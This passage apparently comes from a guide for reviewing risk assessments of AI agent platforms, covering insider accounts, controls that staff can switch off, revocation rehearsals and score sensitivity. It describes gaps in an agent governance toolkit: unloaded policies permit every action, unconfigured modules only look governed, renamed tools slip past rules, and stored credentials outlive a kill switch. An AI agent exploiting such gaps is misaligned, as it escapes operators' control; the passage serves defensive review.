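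The agencies' guidance includes measures that could restrain operator staff, such as several independent monitoring systems and regular outside reviews of systems with high privileges. Its advice on logs is less helpful, because it requires a person to approve any deletion and that person might be a dishonest engineer. A platform operator could follow this advice and still leave some of its 12 staff able to erase evidence of their own actions.

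The sources also disagree about which tasks to give agents. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive work, which would probably rule out the clerk's payment agent. The Forum accepts that some skilled, risk-tolerant users may give agents sensitive or high-stakes tasks. A tenant that follows the Forum here should not cite the agencies' guidance to support that decision.

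### Testing a finished assessment

A reviewer can look for missing insiders by getting the actual list of accounts that can change agents, tools, model routing or logs, picking 10 at random, and finding the row in the assessment that covers each one. If a contractor's account has no row, for example, the assessment has left out an insider. If a tenth of the accounts on a long list have no row, a sample of 10 has about a 35% chance of missing all of them, so the reviewer should check all the most powerful accounts and sample only the others.

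For each control, the reviewer should then write down who can switch it off or change its records. If the control is supposed to restrain that person, the assessment shouldn't count it as reducing the risk they pose. Suppose an analyst halved the operator-account figure to 0.1–0.2 because the platform logs all staff access. If any of the 12 can edit that log, the analyst can't claim the full reduction.

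A control can also be in place but have no effect. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* describes several such gaps that an outside team at Periculo found in the toolkit. If nobody loads a policy, the toolkit allows every action. A developer can add the governance module to an agent without configuring it, so the agent looks governed when it isn't. A tool registered under an unexpected name can get past a rule written for its usual name.

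The reviewer should therefore ask a test agent to do something forbidden, then to do the same thing through a renamed copy of the tool. If either attempt succeeds, that is better evidence about the platform than a screenshot of its policies.

The scores also need testing, which the reviewer can do by moving each estimate to the other end of its range and seeing whether the first priority changes. The operator should look for better evidence on any estimate that changes it before spending much money on the result, but more work on the other estimates won't change the decision.

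Revocation needs a rehearsal that covers the whole chain. In the publisher example, the operator, the tenants and the publisher should all take part, because each has to do some of the clean-up. The agencies recommend testing incident response as well as planning it. At least one rehearsal should start outside working hours, when the people who normally approve changes may be asleep.

Operators need to revoke agents' credentials as well as stop the agents. Microsoft warns that its toolkit neither observes nor revokes the credentials that agents keep between tasks, so a stolen credential could still work after someone uses the kill switch. The reviewer should ask when the operator last rehearsed revocation, who took part and how long it took. If the operator has only a written procedure, the reviewer should record the revocation time as unknown.
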